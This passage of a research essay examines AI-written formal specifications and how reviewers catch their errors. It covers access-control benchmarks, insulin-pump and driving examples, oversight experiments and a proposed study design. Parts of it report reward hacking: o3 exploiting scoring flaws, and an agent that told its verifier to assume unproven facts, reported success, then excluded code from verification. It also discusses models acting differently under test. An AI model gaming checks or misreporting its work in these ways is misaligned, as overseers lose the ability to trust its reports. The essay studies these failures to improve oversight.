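The formula does badly when something else would have caused the same damage. Suppose a nurse is about to give the same overdose by hand, and holds back only because the pump has just delivered it. Without the pump's dose, the patient would still have fallen to 40, so the formula gives a harm of zero even though the pump delivered the overdose. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In the same year, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a definition that uses a finer account of what caused the outcome. It can handle pre-emption, but somebody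 has to choose a default level of wellbeing for the comparison.

Both definitions are precise enough to use in a proof once somebody has supplied U and the default, but most of the disagreement is about what those should be. A hospital could perhaps agree on them for blood glucose, but it is hard to see who could do so for everything an AI system might affect.

### Access rights as a test case

Some safety properties are bounded, meaning they forbid a specific kind of event, such as a program reading memory it doesn't own, a user opening a file without permission, or a pump exceeding a dose limit. Others are open-ended, meaning they forbid anything with a certain quality, such as being harmful or deceptive.

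Memory safety is the simplest case, because the same specification serves every program. The Rust compiler checks for memory errors without anybody writing a new specification, so a model's ability to write one hardly matters. Access rights are more informative because each organisation needs its own rules, a mistake can expose private records, and software can compare two sets of rules on every possible request.

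Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested this with Cedar, a language for access rules. In one of their requirements, finance managers may make payments only in business hours. The invoice must also have been approved, although requests from the corporate network are exempt from that second condition. The intended rule is

business hours and (approved invoice or corporate network)

A natural-looking policy treats the network exception as a separate rule:

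(business hours and approved invoice) or corporate network

Now a manager on the corporate network can issue payments at midnight. A reviewer who checked the policy against the request one condition at a time would find every condition there.

The test had 375 such requirements. The last column below counts only the policies that were valid Cedar.

| Author model | Valid | Fully correct | Correct, out of the valid ones |
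|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% | 34.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | 79.7% | 28.8% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 99.7% | 48.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 45.1% | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 99.2% | 46.9% | 47.3% |

The pattern resembles the one for programming exercises. The frontier models write valid rules almost every time, but their valid rules are right no more often than those of an untrained open model with 27 billion parameters. That model had a more detailed prompt, however, and its valid rules may belong to easier requirements. Training on a few thousand verified cases helped more than using a stronger general model. In another experiment, on one invented organisation whose vocabulary stayed the same from case to case, about a thousand more verified examples raised the 9-billion-parameter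 model's score on new combinations of rules from 8 to 95 per cent.

Partial scores would have been misleading here. Claude Opus 5's policies passed 73 per cent of the individual checks on average, but one failed check can be enough to let the wrong person in. The scores also don't distinguish policies that allow too much from policies that allow too little, the difference that matters most for safety.

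Other results are more encouraging about capability. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models rewrote policies from descriptions of them. Models without reasoning reproduced the original meaning 45.8 per cent of the time, and reasoning models 93.7 per cent. In *AutoCedar*'s own test of 200 requirements, GPT-6 Luna matched the correct policy exactly in 66 per cent of cases, about twice Astra's rate in the other study. The task looks the same in both studies, so such a large gap probably has more to do with how the tests were built than with the models.

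When policies go wrong, they can easily be too weak. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, found that a model with a single prompt wrote correct prohibitions for only 37.5 per cent of the policies that needed one. A process that first extracted the parts of each statement and then checked them against a fixed vocabulary reached 87.5 per cent. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a subtler fault, in which a request for access to log storage becomes a policy that allows access to any storage with "log" in its name, including a store called "customer-catalogue".

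### Where the right answers come from

In both Cedar studies, the researchers started from structured rules, derived the correct policy from them, and had a language model turn the rules into an English request. This guarantees that a correct answer exists, but it also means that the request was written to convey every condition in the answer. A hospital that asks for a pump leaves out whatever its staff take for granted. These tests therefore can't measure how well a model supplies unwritten conditions, which is the ability that the favourable case relies on most.

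Those tests may also reward a particular reading of the English. Zhou and colleagues used the same software to generate both the checks that graded the test and those that rewarded the trained models. They acknowledge that these models may have partly learned how the software turns ambiguous requirements into checks. Some of the frontier models' failures could then be reasonable readings that the checks rejected.

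Vatsa and colleagues explain why ordinary testing can't fill the gap. A memory error shows up when a program crashes, and testers can recognize the crash without being told what the program is for. But if one user can read another user's record, that is a fault only if it violates a policy, which the program itself doesn't contain. Their system therefore asks a reviewer for missing decisions before it writes the policy. For instance, if a document lists three groups who may download a file, the system asks whether the list is complete.

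People can ask only about cases they have thought of. Hollander (2025), in *Spec bugs*, describes a delivery robot that stopped and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had considered that a stationary robot could be dangerous. Hidden examples of safe and unsafe movement would have missed this, because the robot wasn't moving. Hollander argues more generally that such faults are obvious once found, but that nobody can list them beforehand.

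Hollander's remedy comes from the testing of self-driving cars. Engineers simulate huge numbers of random combinations of weather, road layouts, equipment failures and other drivers' behaviour. They look for collisions and near misses, then decide whether the car or the specification was at fault. They don't need the right answers in advance, but a person still has to recognise a bad outcome, and the simulator has to be able to produce it. Hollander's company sells such tools, and he gives no figures for how many faults they miss.

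Some studies of rules for AI agents have no independent answer to check the rules against, so they measure how often the rules block an agent. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had Gemini 3 Pro turn an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records into Cedar. They then replayed recorded runs of an agent and counted how many the rules would have blocked. Of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, the rules would have blocked all those on adversarial tasks and 94 to 100 per cent of those on ordinary tasks.

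That could mean that the agents nearly always broke the policy, for example by failing to ask for confirmation before a change, or that the rules were so strict that no agent could do the job. A rule that blocked every change would have scored 100 per cent. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how much useful work an agent could still do, so the result doesn't show whether the specification is faithful or much too strong. They also had no hospital to consult, because the policy was a test document first drafted by GPT-5.2 and didn't record anybody's actual wishes.

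*AgentSpec* (2025) included safe counterparts to its dangerous tasks. For robots that carry out household instructions, model-written rules had a precision of 95.6 per cent and a recall of 71.0 per cent. If those terms have their usual meaning, nearly everything the rules stopped was dangerous, but they missed about 29 per cent of the dangerous cases. In driving, the rules prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios. False alarms came largely from vague requirements that the model had turned into rigid rules. *AIR* (2026) reports similar problems with the rules GPT-5 wrote for responding to incidents. They worked well overall, but some were too closely tied to the examples in the prompt and others were too abstract to apply.

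Results from industry mostly predate current models. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan report in *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* that one tool converted 71 per cent of a set of Bosch automotive requirements. On electricity-grid requirements, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 scored between 79 and 94 per cent on a measure that accounts for both missed and spurious items. Beg and colleagues list the lack of datasets with agreed correct answers among the main obstacles to progress.

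### Terms that refer to the wrong thing

The better specification for the insulin pump required glucose(u) ≥ 70 at every time u while a dose acts. Suppose an engineer connects it to the pump with this definition:

glucose(t) = the sensor's reading at time t

The formula is unchanged, so a reviewer will see the right condition, and a model will translate it back into English as a requirement that the patient's glucose stay above 70. But the formula now constrains the sensor's readings, so the proof will hold even if the patient's blood glucose falls below 70 while the sensor still shows 75.

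Comparing independent formalisations wouldn't reveal this fault either, if both use the same definition. In the study of dialysis machines, for example, the researchers fixed 85 variables in advance and included them in every prompt so that a solver could compare the results. In their tests, a solver detected 249 of 256 deliberate changes to the requirements, which shows that the checks are sensitive to changes in the formulas. But no such test can detect that a variable called "venous pressure" is connected to the wrong sensor.

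Access rules have the same weakness, because someone must decide what their words mean. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who lets band members download an unreleased album. A model might record each user's role as text and allow the download if the role is "band member", which would let members of every other band download the album too. Once a reviewer has approved that vocabulary, no later check can reveal the error.

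An experiment with requirements for a health-record system suggests that such faults can be common. GPT-6 Luna wrote both the vocabulary and the policy, which the researchers tested on 208 access requests whose correct answers they had derived from annotated requirements. The vocabulary could express 189 of the requests, but the policy decided only 51 of the 208 correctly (25 per cent). It used generic resources and broad actions, which blurred distinctions in the requirements. When the same model worked in small steps, with a review of each term and condition, its policy decided 179 of the 208 correctly.

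The fault was less severe in two other sets of requirements. For a conference system, the model's own vocabulary couldn't express most of the requests, but its policy was right on 16 of the 17 it could express. For a university's course registration, the policy was right on 42 of 47. So a poor vocabulary sometimes leads to wrong decisions and sometimes leaves requests that the rules can't describe, which is easier to notice.

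Driving rules involve physical quantities, as the pump does. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions made by language models, includes a German rule that the distance to the car ahead "must generally be large enough" to stop if that car brakes suddenly. Its formal version refers to both cars' speeds and strongest braking. Ignoring reaction time, the standard formula for stopping distance gives

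distance ≥ v²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

where v and b are the speed and braking of the car behind, and w and c those of the car in front. At 30 metres per second, with b = 8 and c = 10 metres per second squared, the rule demands about 11 metres. If worn tyres have reduced b to 6, the car needs 30. The formula is a good rendering of the law, apart from the word "generally", and a car that follows it with the wrong b will crash.

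An author model may also misread what a sentence is about. *Extracting Formal Specifications from Documents Using LLMs for Automated Testing* (2025) quotes a drone document that says the drone "will climb or descend at up to 2.5m/s". That could be a limit the software must enforce or a fact about the motors that a proof may assume. If an author model treats a limit as a fact, the proof will assume what it was supposed to establish.

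Models can make the same kind of mistake with timing. In *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (2026), models writing rules for satellite control often left out the operator for "in the next cycle", although the software changes mode one cycle after the trigger. Their formulas were valid but required the change in the same cycle as the trigger. If the real software can't switch any sooner, this makes the specification too strong, so a failed proof might expose the error, which wouldn't happen with a wrong definition of glucose.

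### What a stronger system does with a gap

Tests of a specification usually treat all its faults alike, but the damage a fault does in use depends on how often the system reaches it. The repaired rule allows any number of small doses to a patient below 70. An ordinary pump might never give repeated doses this way, but one that searches for the best treatment plan might do so regularly.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that one allowed plan in a thousand is dangerous. A system that picks a plan without searching will choose a dangerous one 0.1 per cent of the time. Now let the system examine N plans and choose the one that scores best on its objective, and suppose that dangerous plans always score best. The chance that it chooses one is

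1 − (1 − 0.001)ᴺ

which is about 63 per cent for a thousand plans and over 99.99 per cent for ten thousand. The average loss L from an accepted error has then grown more than 600-fold, and no plausible fall in the error rate would make up for that.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that dangerous plans score best. This is reasonable if the pump's objective counts only the hours a patient spends with high glucose, because more insulin then always scores better. If the objective also penalises low glucose, plans that exploit the gap in the specification score badly, and a longer search makes them less likely. The gap is therefore most dangerous when the objective has a matching one. The same oversight could easily produce both gaps, particularly if one model wrote both the specification and the objective.

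There is direct evidence that AI models exploit flawed objectives. In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited scoring flaws in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks and 0.7 per cent of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. In one case, the model found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated instead of writing a faster program.

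The model could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which may explain much of the difference. If so, the higher figure is more relevant to formal specifications, because a system that has to prove it meets a specification must be able to read that specification. But a result for one model can't show that exploitation increases with capability. In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues trained agents of different strengths on deliberately flawed rewards, in environments including blood-glucose control. The stronger agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the intended one. These agents were small and specialised, and didn't understand what their designers meant.

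A capable system that does understand might leave a gap alone. Hollander expects better testing to prevent most innocent exploitation, because repeated penalties for bad shortcuts will often generalise. He excludes strategic deception from this claim and offers no measurements.

L depends on the system that the specification governs, not on the model that wrote it. A hospital could therefore use the best available author model to write rules for a simple pump, and get the lower error rate without the stronger search. It could also limit the pump's commands, for example by setting a maximum amount of insulin in any two hours. The gap would remain, but any optimiser could do less with it. However, a limit low enough to make the gap harmless might also stop the pump from treating a patient with very high glucose.

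### Guarantees about the physical world

Some critics doubt that guaranteed safe AI can work outside software. They point to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard programs wouldn't fail because of internal bugs, but they didn't prove anything about the landing. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect verification would not have reduced the other four fifths.

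The critics' main example is a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make anything harmful. They argue that precisely predicting what a new virus does to a human body would require simulating the body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The proof would also need detailed data about the body at the start, and somebody would have to check that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes. The critics expect AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models of the world or specifications.

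Defenders of the approach reply that a guarantee doesn't need a precise prediction. A model can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value, and this is enough if 50 is safe. The same idea would work for the pump. If glucose never falls faster than 3 mg/dL a minute and the sensor never lags by more than 10 minutes, the patient's glucose is at most 30 mg/dL below the reading. A rule that subtracts 30 from every reading is safe from errors due to lag, but it would withhold insulin from some patients who need it.

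For viruses, the defenders suggest checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and refusing to make the virus if one could. This avoids simulating the body. They concede that the test is too strong, because it would also block some useful gene therapies. It may also be too weak, because it wouldn't cover DNA that somebody inserts directly into human cells with gene-editing tools, an example the critics mention. Using a conservative model deals with the objection about physics, but somebody still has to decide which routes to harm the specification should include.

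The defenders also propose safeguards for when the model is wrong. A monitor would compare the model's predictions with what actually happens and hand control to a simpler, trusted system if they diverge. The proof would then only have to show that the advanced system stays in states from which the simpler one can recover, perhaps for a few steps at a time. For the pump, this might mean stopping insulin when the readings no longer fit the model. That helps if an assumption about the patient is false, but not if the monitor relies on the same faulty sensor, or if the specification permits the dangerous behaviour and everything goes as predicted.

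The reply limits its claims about AI safety to areas where the relevant science is well understood, namely electrical grids, supply chains, research processes and the software that runs critical infrastructure. It excludes problems that depend on what individual people will do. It also excludes chatbots, because safety cannot be formally specified for something as open as natural language. For each setting, it recommends listing acceptable and unacceptable states instead of formalising human preferences as a whole.

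With those limits, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The critics are partly attacking a stronger claim than *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes, since the paper allows for bounds on probability as well as proofs. But the critics are still right that advocates tend to cite closed, well-understood domains to show that guarantees are feasible, and the dangers of very capable general systems to show that they are necessary. A verified grid controller would remove one target for such a system, but would not specify what the system itself must never do.

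## What experiments could settle the question

Researchers have mostly used automatic tests to measure how often specifications contain errors, and have mostly studied how often reviewers miss errors in human-written formulas, assertions and ordinary programs. Multiplying the two rates to estimate how often errors go undetected would mix results from different authors, tasks and reviewers. A decisive study would measure both rates on the same specifications, written by models of different capability.

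### Requests, authors and reviewers

The study needs requests whose right answers someone can establish, such as access rules for one organisation, small controllers with an agreed simulator, or changes to existing software. Each requester writes the request in their own words, then separately records which behaviours they would allow, which they would forbid and which they have no view on. Neither the author models nor the reviewers see this record. For the insulin pump, the record would include the patient at 65 who receives one small dose after another. The request has to come first so that it leaves some conditions unwritten, unlike the requests in the Cedar studies.

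Three or more models of increasing capability write specifications for the same requests. The models should come from one developer and have similar training, to isolate the effect of capability. Each model has two versions trained from the same starting point, one on reviewers' approval and the other on independently established correctness. Automatic checks discard malformed specifications before anyone reviews them.

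Next, the researchers check which remaining specifications are faithful. Tests alone are too weak for this. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of verified changes to real software, hidden tests missed around a quarter of the defects that verification caught. People should also review a random sample from each author, because an automatic check can fail to classify specifications that a person could judge. This happened for all three models in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* Wang and colleagues set a good standard for this review. Their reviewer consulted no model and recorded an error only with a test case that exposed it, a written analysis and a corrected file that passed the tests.

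Reviewers accept or reject each specification without knowing which model wrote it. Some see only the request and the specification, and others also see the author model's explanation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) calls the second arrangement "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer before a weaker judge. Within each group, half of the reviewers work unaided, and half have a critique by another model and a tool that searches for dangerous cases. These four review conditions and the six author models give 24 combinations. Different reviewers can judge the same specifications in each condition, so each author model writes only one set.

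An additional test would show whether a rising miss rate comes from the errors themselves or from how the models explain the specifications. Researchers would have the weakest and strongest models each explain the same wrong specifications, all written by the weakest model. Because the errors are identical, any difference in the miss rate must come from the explanations. Researchers should also count how often the strongest model notices the error and mentions it, since this would show that its ability helps the reviewer.

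### What each position predicts

| Position | Error rate | Miss rate | Wrong and accepted | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better understanding gives more faithful specifications | Falls with capability | No firm prediction | Falls | The error rate stays level among specifications that pass the automatic checks, or the product rises |
| Stronger authors leave subtler errors | Falls | Rises, even without an explanation | Falls or stays level | The miss rate doesn't rise |
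| Stronger authors explain errors more convincingly | No firm prediction | Rises when a stronger model explains the same wrong specification | Rises unless errors become rare enough | It makes no difference which model writes the explanation |
| Approval training produces convincing errors | No lower than with correctness training | Higher than with correctness training at equal capability | Higher | Both versions have the same miss rate |

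If independent checks work as their supporters hope, the miss rate should also rise less with capability among aided reviewers than among unaided ones.

To refute any of the critics' positions, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a rise in the miss rate matters, then show that the data rule out a rise that large. The break-even condition suggests using a doubled miss rate as the threshold if the stronger author has half the error rate. Finding no significant difference wouldn't be enough, because small studies often fail to detect real effects.

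The study is a poor test of whether a model might weaken specifications to serve its own aims. It could include pairs of similar requests, one for a rule that constrains a pump and one for a rule that constrains another AI model. Honest mistakes should make both kinds of rule too weak about equally often. If the rules for AI models were too weak more often, that would be a warning, but a careful model could avoid this pattern in a study.

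### How many specifications the study needs

Suppose the reviewers miss a share p₁ of the weaker author's wrong specifications and a share p₂ of the stronger author's. Let p̄ be the average of the two. The standard formula for the number of wrong specifications needed from each author is

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The last column below shows how many specifications each author must write if 5 per cent of them are wrong.

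| Miss rate rises from 30% to | Wrong specifications per author | Specifications written per author |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1,377 | about 27,500 |
| 40% | 356 | about 7,100 |
| 48% | 115 | about 2,300 |
| 60% | 42 | about 840 |

The third row roughly matches the rise that Wen and colleagues reported for programs. The last row is the break-even point for an author that halves the error rate.

A better author makes fewer errors, which makes it harder to measure the miss rate, the share of wrong specifications that are accepted. Comparing the share of all specifications that are both wrong and accepted can take fewer specifications. If the error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent while the miss rate rises from 30 to 40 per cent, that share falls from 3 to 2 per cent. Detecting this fall takes about 3,800 specifications per author, roughly half as many as detecting the rise in the miss rate.

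Researchers can grade the specifications first and then choose which ones to send to human reviewers. With two authors and 20 minutes per review, reviewing all 14,200 specifications would take about 4,700 hours, while reviewing only the 712 wrong ones and an equal number of faithful ones would take about 475. But reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a smaller group of reviewers should see wrong specifications in their natural proportion, to show how much the evenly split sample understates the miss rate.

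Differences between reviewers also increase the numbers needed. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), four people with graduate training in mathematics or computer science judged whether formal statements were faithful, and some were much stricter than others. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten participants made 120 assessments of specifications that language models had written from food-safety rules, and each raised between 3 and 11 possible issues. The study had no known answers, so it can't show whether participants who raised few issues missed faults or those who raised many reported faults that weren't there.

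If each reviewer judges k wrong specifications and the correlation between judgements by the same reviewer is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With 20 judgements per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, it rises from 356 to about 690. Having every reviewer judge specifications by both authors removes much of this increase, because a strict reviewer is then strict with both.

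Testing whether approval training does more harm in stronger models requires comparing two differences instead of two rates, so detecting an effect of the same size takes about four times as many wrong specifications in total.

Planting errors would cut the cost of the experiment because researchers can make as many as they need. But a strong author would rarely make an error as plain as most of those used to test claimcheck, so the miss rate for plain errors could be far lower than the rate for the author's real ones. It would be better to base the planted errors on real ones that have already got past reviewers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of mathematical statements in Lean, where every contribution needs human review. The project has fixed 291 unfaithful statements. In 48 per cent of them, the author had misrepresented the source, for example by using the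 wrong quantifier or leaving out a condition. Another 35 per cent came from overlooked features of Lean, such as subtraction that stops at zero. Researchers could plant errors of these kinds in similar proportions. Mixing in some of the strongest author's own errors would show whether the planted ones are easier to catch.

### Sandwiching and weaker judges

The proposed study resembles "sandwiching", an experimental design Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021. Non-experts try to get reliable work from a model that knows more than they do, and experts check the outcome at the end. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Their participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others concerned a story of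 about 5,000 words that participants could consult for only five minutes.

| Condition | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but they were sometimes confidently wrong. When the participants' combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was right 81 per cent of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them.

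The experiment used only one model, so it can't show the effect of capability. Each result came from four people answering 100 questions per condition, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong participant from each task. The researchers used an existing answer key in place of experts, and participants saw the right answer after every question, which a hospital reviewer would never see. Participants also chose between four answers, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether a single finished specification is acceptable.

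The participants' notes suggest an improvement to the proposed study. Some found that asking the model for separate facts before asking for its answer kept them from believing a false answer too early. Reviewers of specifications could record one judgement before opening the explanation and another after reading it. Researchers could then see any switch from rejecting a wrong specification to accepting it.

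*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tests a more recent version of sandwiching that is closer to writing specifications. A language model wrote requirements documents for real websites, and each document served as the user's hidden intent. The user gave a one-sentence request, and a second model broke the task into parts and asked the user to choose or rank options for each part. With GPT-5, the final document met 67 per cent of the hidden requirements, compared with 50 per cent after an ordinary conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 55 and 36 per cent.

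Like this experiment, the proposed study needs to fix the intent beforehand. But a language model simulated most of the experiment's users, and another model did most of the scoring. The score also counted only requirements that the document met, so unwanted additions didn't lower it. The researchers measured how well users steered the author, not whether those users would have rejected a wrong document.

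Other studies have tested whether weaker AI judges can supervise stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles with known answers. A stronger model proposed and defended a solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In another condition, the judge also saw an independent critic's view.

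In three of the five pairs of models, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. A single opening statement from the critic worked as well as a longer debate. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judges checked solutions themselves less often when a critic was present. For one of those judges, the rate of checking fell from 67–82 per cent to 16–31 per cent. The proposed study should therefore test the critic's accuracy before giving its critiques to reviewers, and record whether the reviewers still try cases of their own.

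Elasky and colleagues also compared judges who saw only the solution with judges who saw the proposer's defence. On the puzzles, the defence helped judges recognise right solutions but also made them accept more wrong ones. The explanation condition would test for this effect in people. But the study had no human judges, and it didn't keep the judge constant while making the proposer stronger.

*FormalJudge* (2026) varied the size of the AI agents whose work was judged. AI judges looked for deception in records of what the agents had done, with 200 deceptive and 200 honest records for each agent size. The judges' accuracy fell as the agents got larger, and larger judges did better than smaller ones. But the deception was deliberate, and accuracy combines missed deceptions with false alarms, so the results don't show how often judges miss honest mistakes.

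*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) instead used a weak model's critiques to train a stronger one, which got better at reasoning tasks over successive rounds. The weak model didn't have to accept or reject anything. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a frontier developer using such oversight methods in production, so it is unclear how well any of these results would hold up in everyday use.

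### Where testing stops

Every measurement in the proposed study depends on somebody knowing the right answer, and people often get it wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents audit the 161 human-written reference specifications in the CLEVER benchmark. The agents flagged errors in 80 of them, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

Comparing specifications with a reference can underrate a good author, even when the reference is sound. In one run by Sosso and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications for the 80 entries whose references had passed the audit. The agents judged 76 to be acceptable readings of the request, but could prove only 56 equivalent to the reference. Counting every specification not proved equivalent as an error would give an error rate of 30 per cent, whereas the agents' judgements imply 5 per cent. Neither figure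 is fully reliable, but the gap shows why the requester's record needs a category for behaviours on which the requester has no view.

Faulty reference specifications are also difficult to repair. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 verified software repositories, GPT-5.5 proved that three of the reference specifications were impossible to satisfy because they didn't rule out a badly behaved comparison function. For another repository, a second auditor rejected the first attempt to repair faulty specifications.

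Where nobody can write a complete answer key, two independent audits can give a rough estimate of how many errors there are. Suppose one audit finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 errors are common to both. The second audit found half of the first one's errors. If it also found half of all errors, there are about 30 in total, including 5 that neither audit found. Errors that both audits tend to overlook make this estimate too low, and a strong author's errors may be mostly of that kind.

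Sandwiching lets researchers study models that know more than the people reviewing their specifications, as long as some experts know more than the models. Researchers can give the same specifications to students, engineers and specialists, and see how the reviewers' miss rate changes as the knowledge gap between model and reviewer grows. They can only extrapolate to models that know more than the best experts, and the trend might not continue if a more capable model starts doing something new, such as tailoring specifications to a particular reviewer's weaknesses.

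A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would undermine the study more thoroughly. It could write faithful specifications for the researchers and weaker ones for a hospital, so both measured rates would be too low. Models already adapt to the checks they face, without any sign of long-term aims. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote and verified security software. When one agent couldn't complete some proofs, it told the verifier to assume the missing facts and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began excluding code from verification instead.

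Researchers can make a test harder to recognise by drawing requests from real work and auditing a random sample of specifications, chosen only after they have been accepted. They can also include an author model instructed to leave a gap in its specification. If the reviewers and hidden tests fail to catch this model, a clean result for the others is weak evidence. Even if they catch it, the study can't rule out a model that hides gaps better.

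### Defects found after acceptance

Records from actual use would avoid some of these problems, but no public record seems to track accepted AI-written specifications and the defects that people later find in them. Existing reports show that such defects occur, but not how often.

Philipp gives two of the clearest examples. AI agents wrote the specifications, a person reviewed them, and the verifier accepted every proof. In a program for secure remote login, an agent had swapped two inputs to the calculation of the encryption keys. When the program communicated with an independent implementation, the connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed. No specification had covered the order of the inputs. An implementation of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM had a similar fault, and it passed the standard tests for the smallest security setting but failed them for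 the larger ones. Testing revealed both faults, but Philipp doesn't report how many of the reviewed specifications were wrong.

In other cases, there was no specification for the part that failed. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a compression library that AI agents had written and verified. About 105 million automatic test runs found no memory errors in the library's own code, but nobody had proved anything about the part that reads archives, and a malformed file could crash it. The tests also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on. A useful record would therefore distinguish between a wrong specification, a missing one and a fault in the tools.

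Outsiders can contribute to such records, although their reports need checking. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two errors in the mathematical specification of an encryption scheme in a verified library, but it presents one side of a dispute with the library's developer.

*Formal Conjectures* comes closest to a systematic record. Automated provers regularly try to prove or disprove its statements, and an unexpected success often exposes a mistake in the statement. A later audit of 100 released statements found at least 14 unfaithful, 3 of which weakened the intended claim. The 291 corrections equal about 4 per cent of the collection's 7,559 statements. The audited statements weren't a random sample, but the difference between the two rates suggests that counting reported defects can miss most of the errors.

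The collection could also provide a natural experiment. People wrote the early statements by hand, while most recent contributors use AI tools. If the project recorded which model had helped with each statement, researchers could compare how often reviewers missed errors. They would have to compare statements over equal periods after acceptance, because people have had less time to find errors in newer ones. They would also have to allow for the reviewers' growing use of AI.

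*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) evaluates a method that grades specifications of running software against recordings of its behavior. A mismatch could prompt an investigation even if no one had written a reference answer. But the recordings show only how the system behaves, so a specification that correctly described the intended behavior would fail the comparison if the system were faulty.

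A hospital or software company could begin collecting better evidence now. For each specification, it would store the request, the name and version of the model that wrote it, any explanation, the reviewer's decision and how long the review took. It would also keep rejected specifications, because the miss rate depends on how many wrong ones the reviewer caught. It would then regularly audit a random sample of accepted and rejected specifications to estimate the error rate and the miss rate, including faults that had not yet caused harm.
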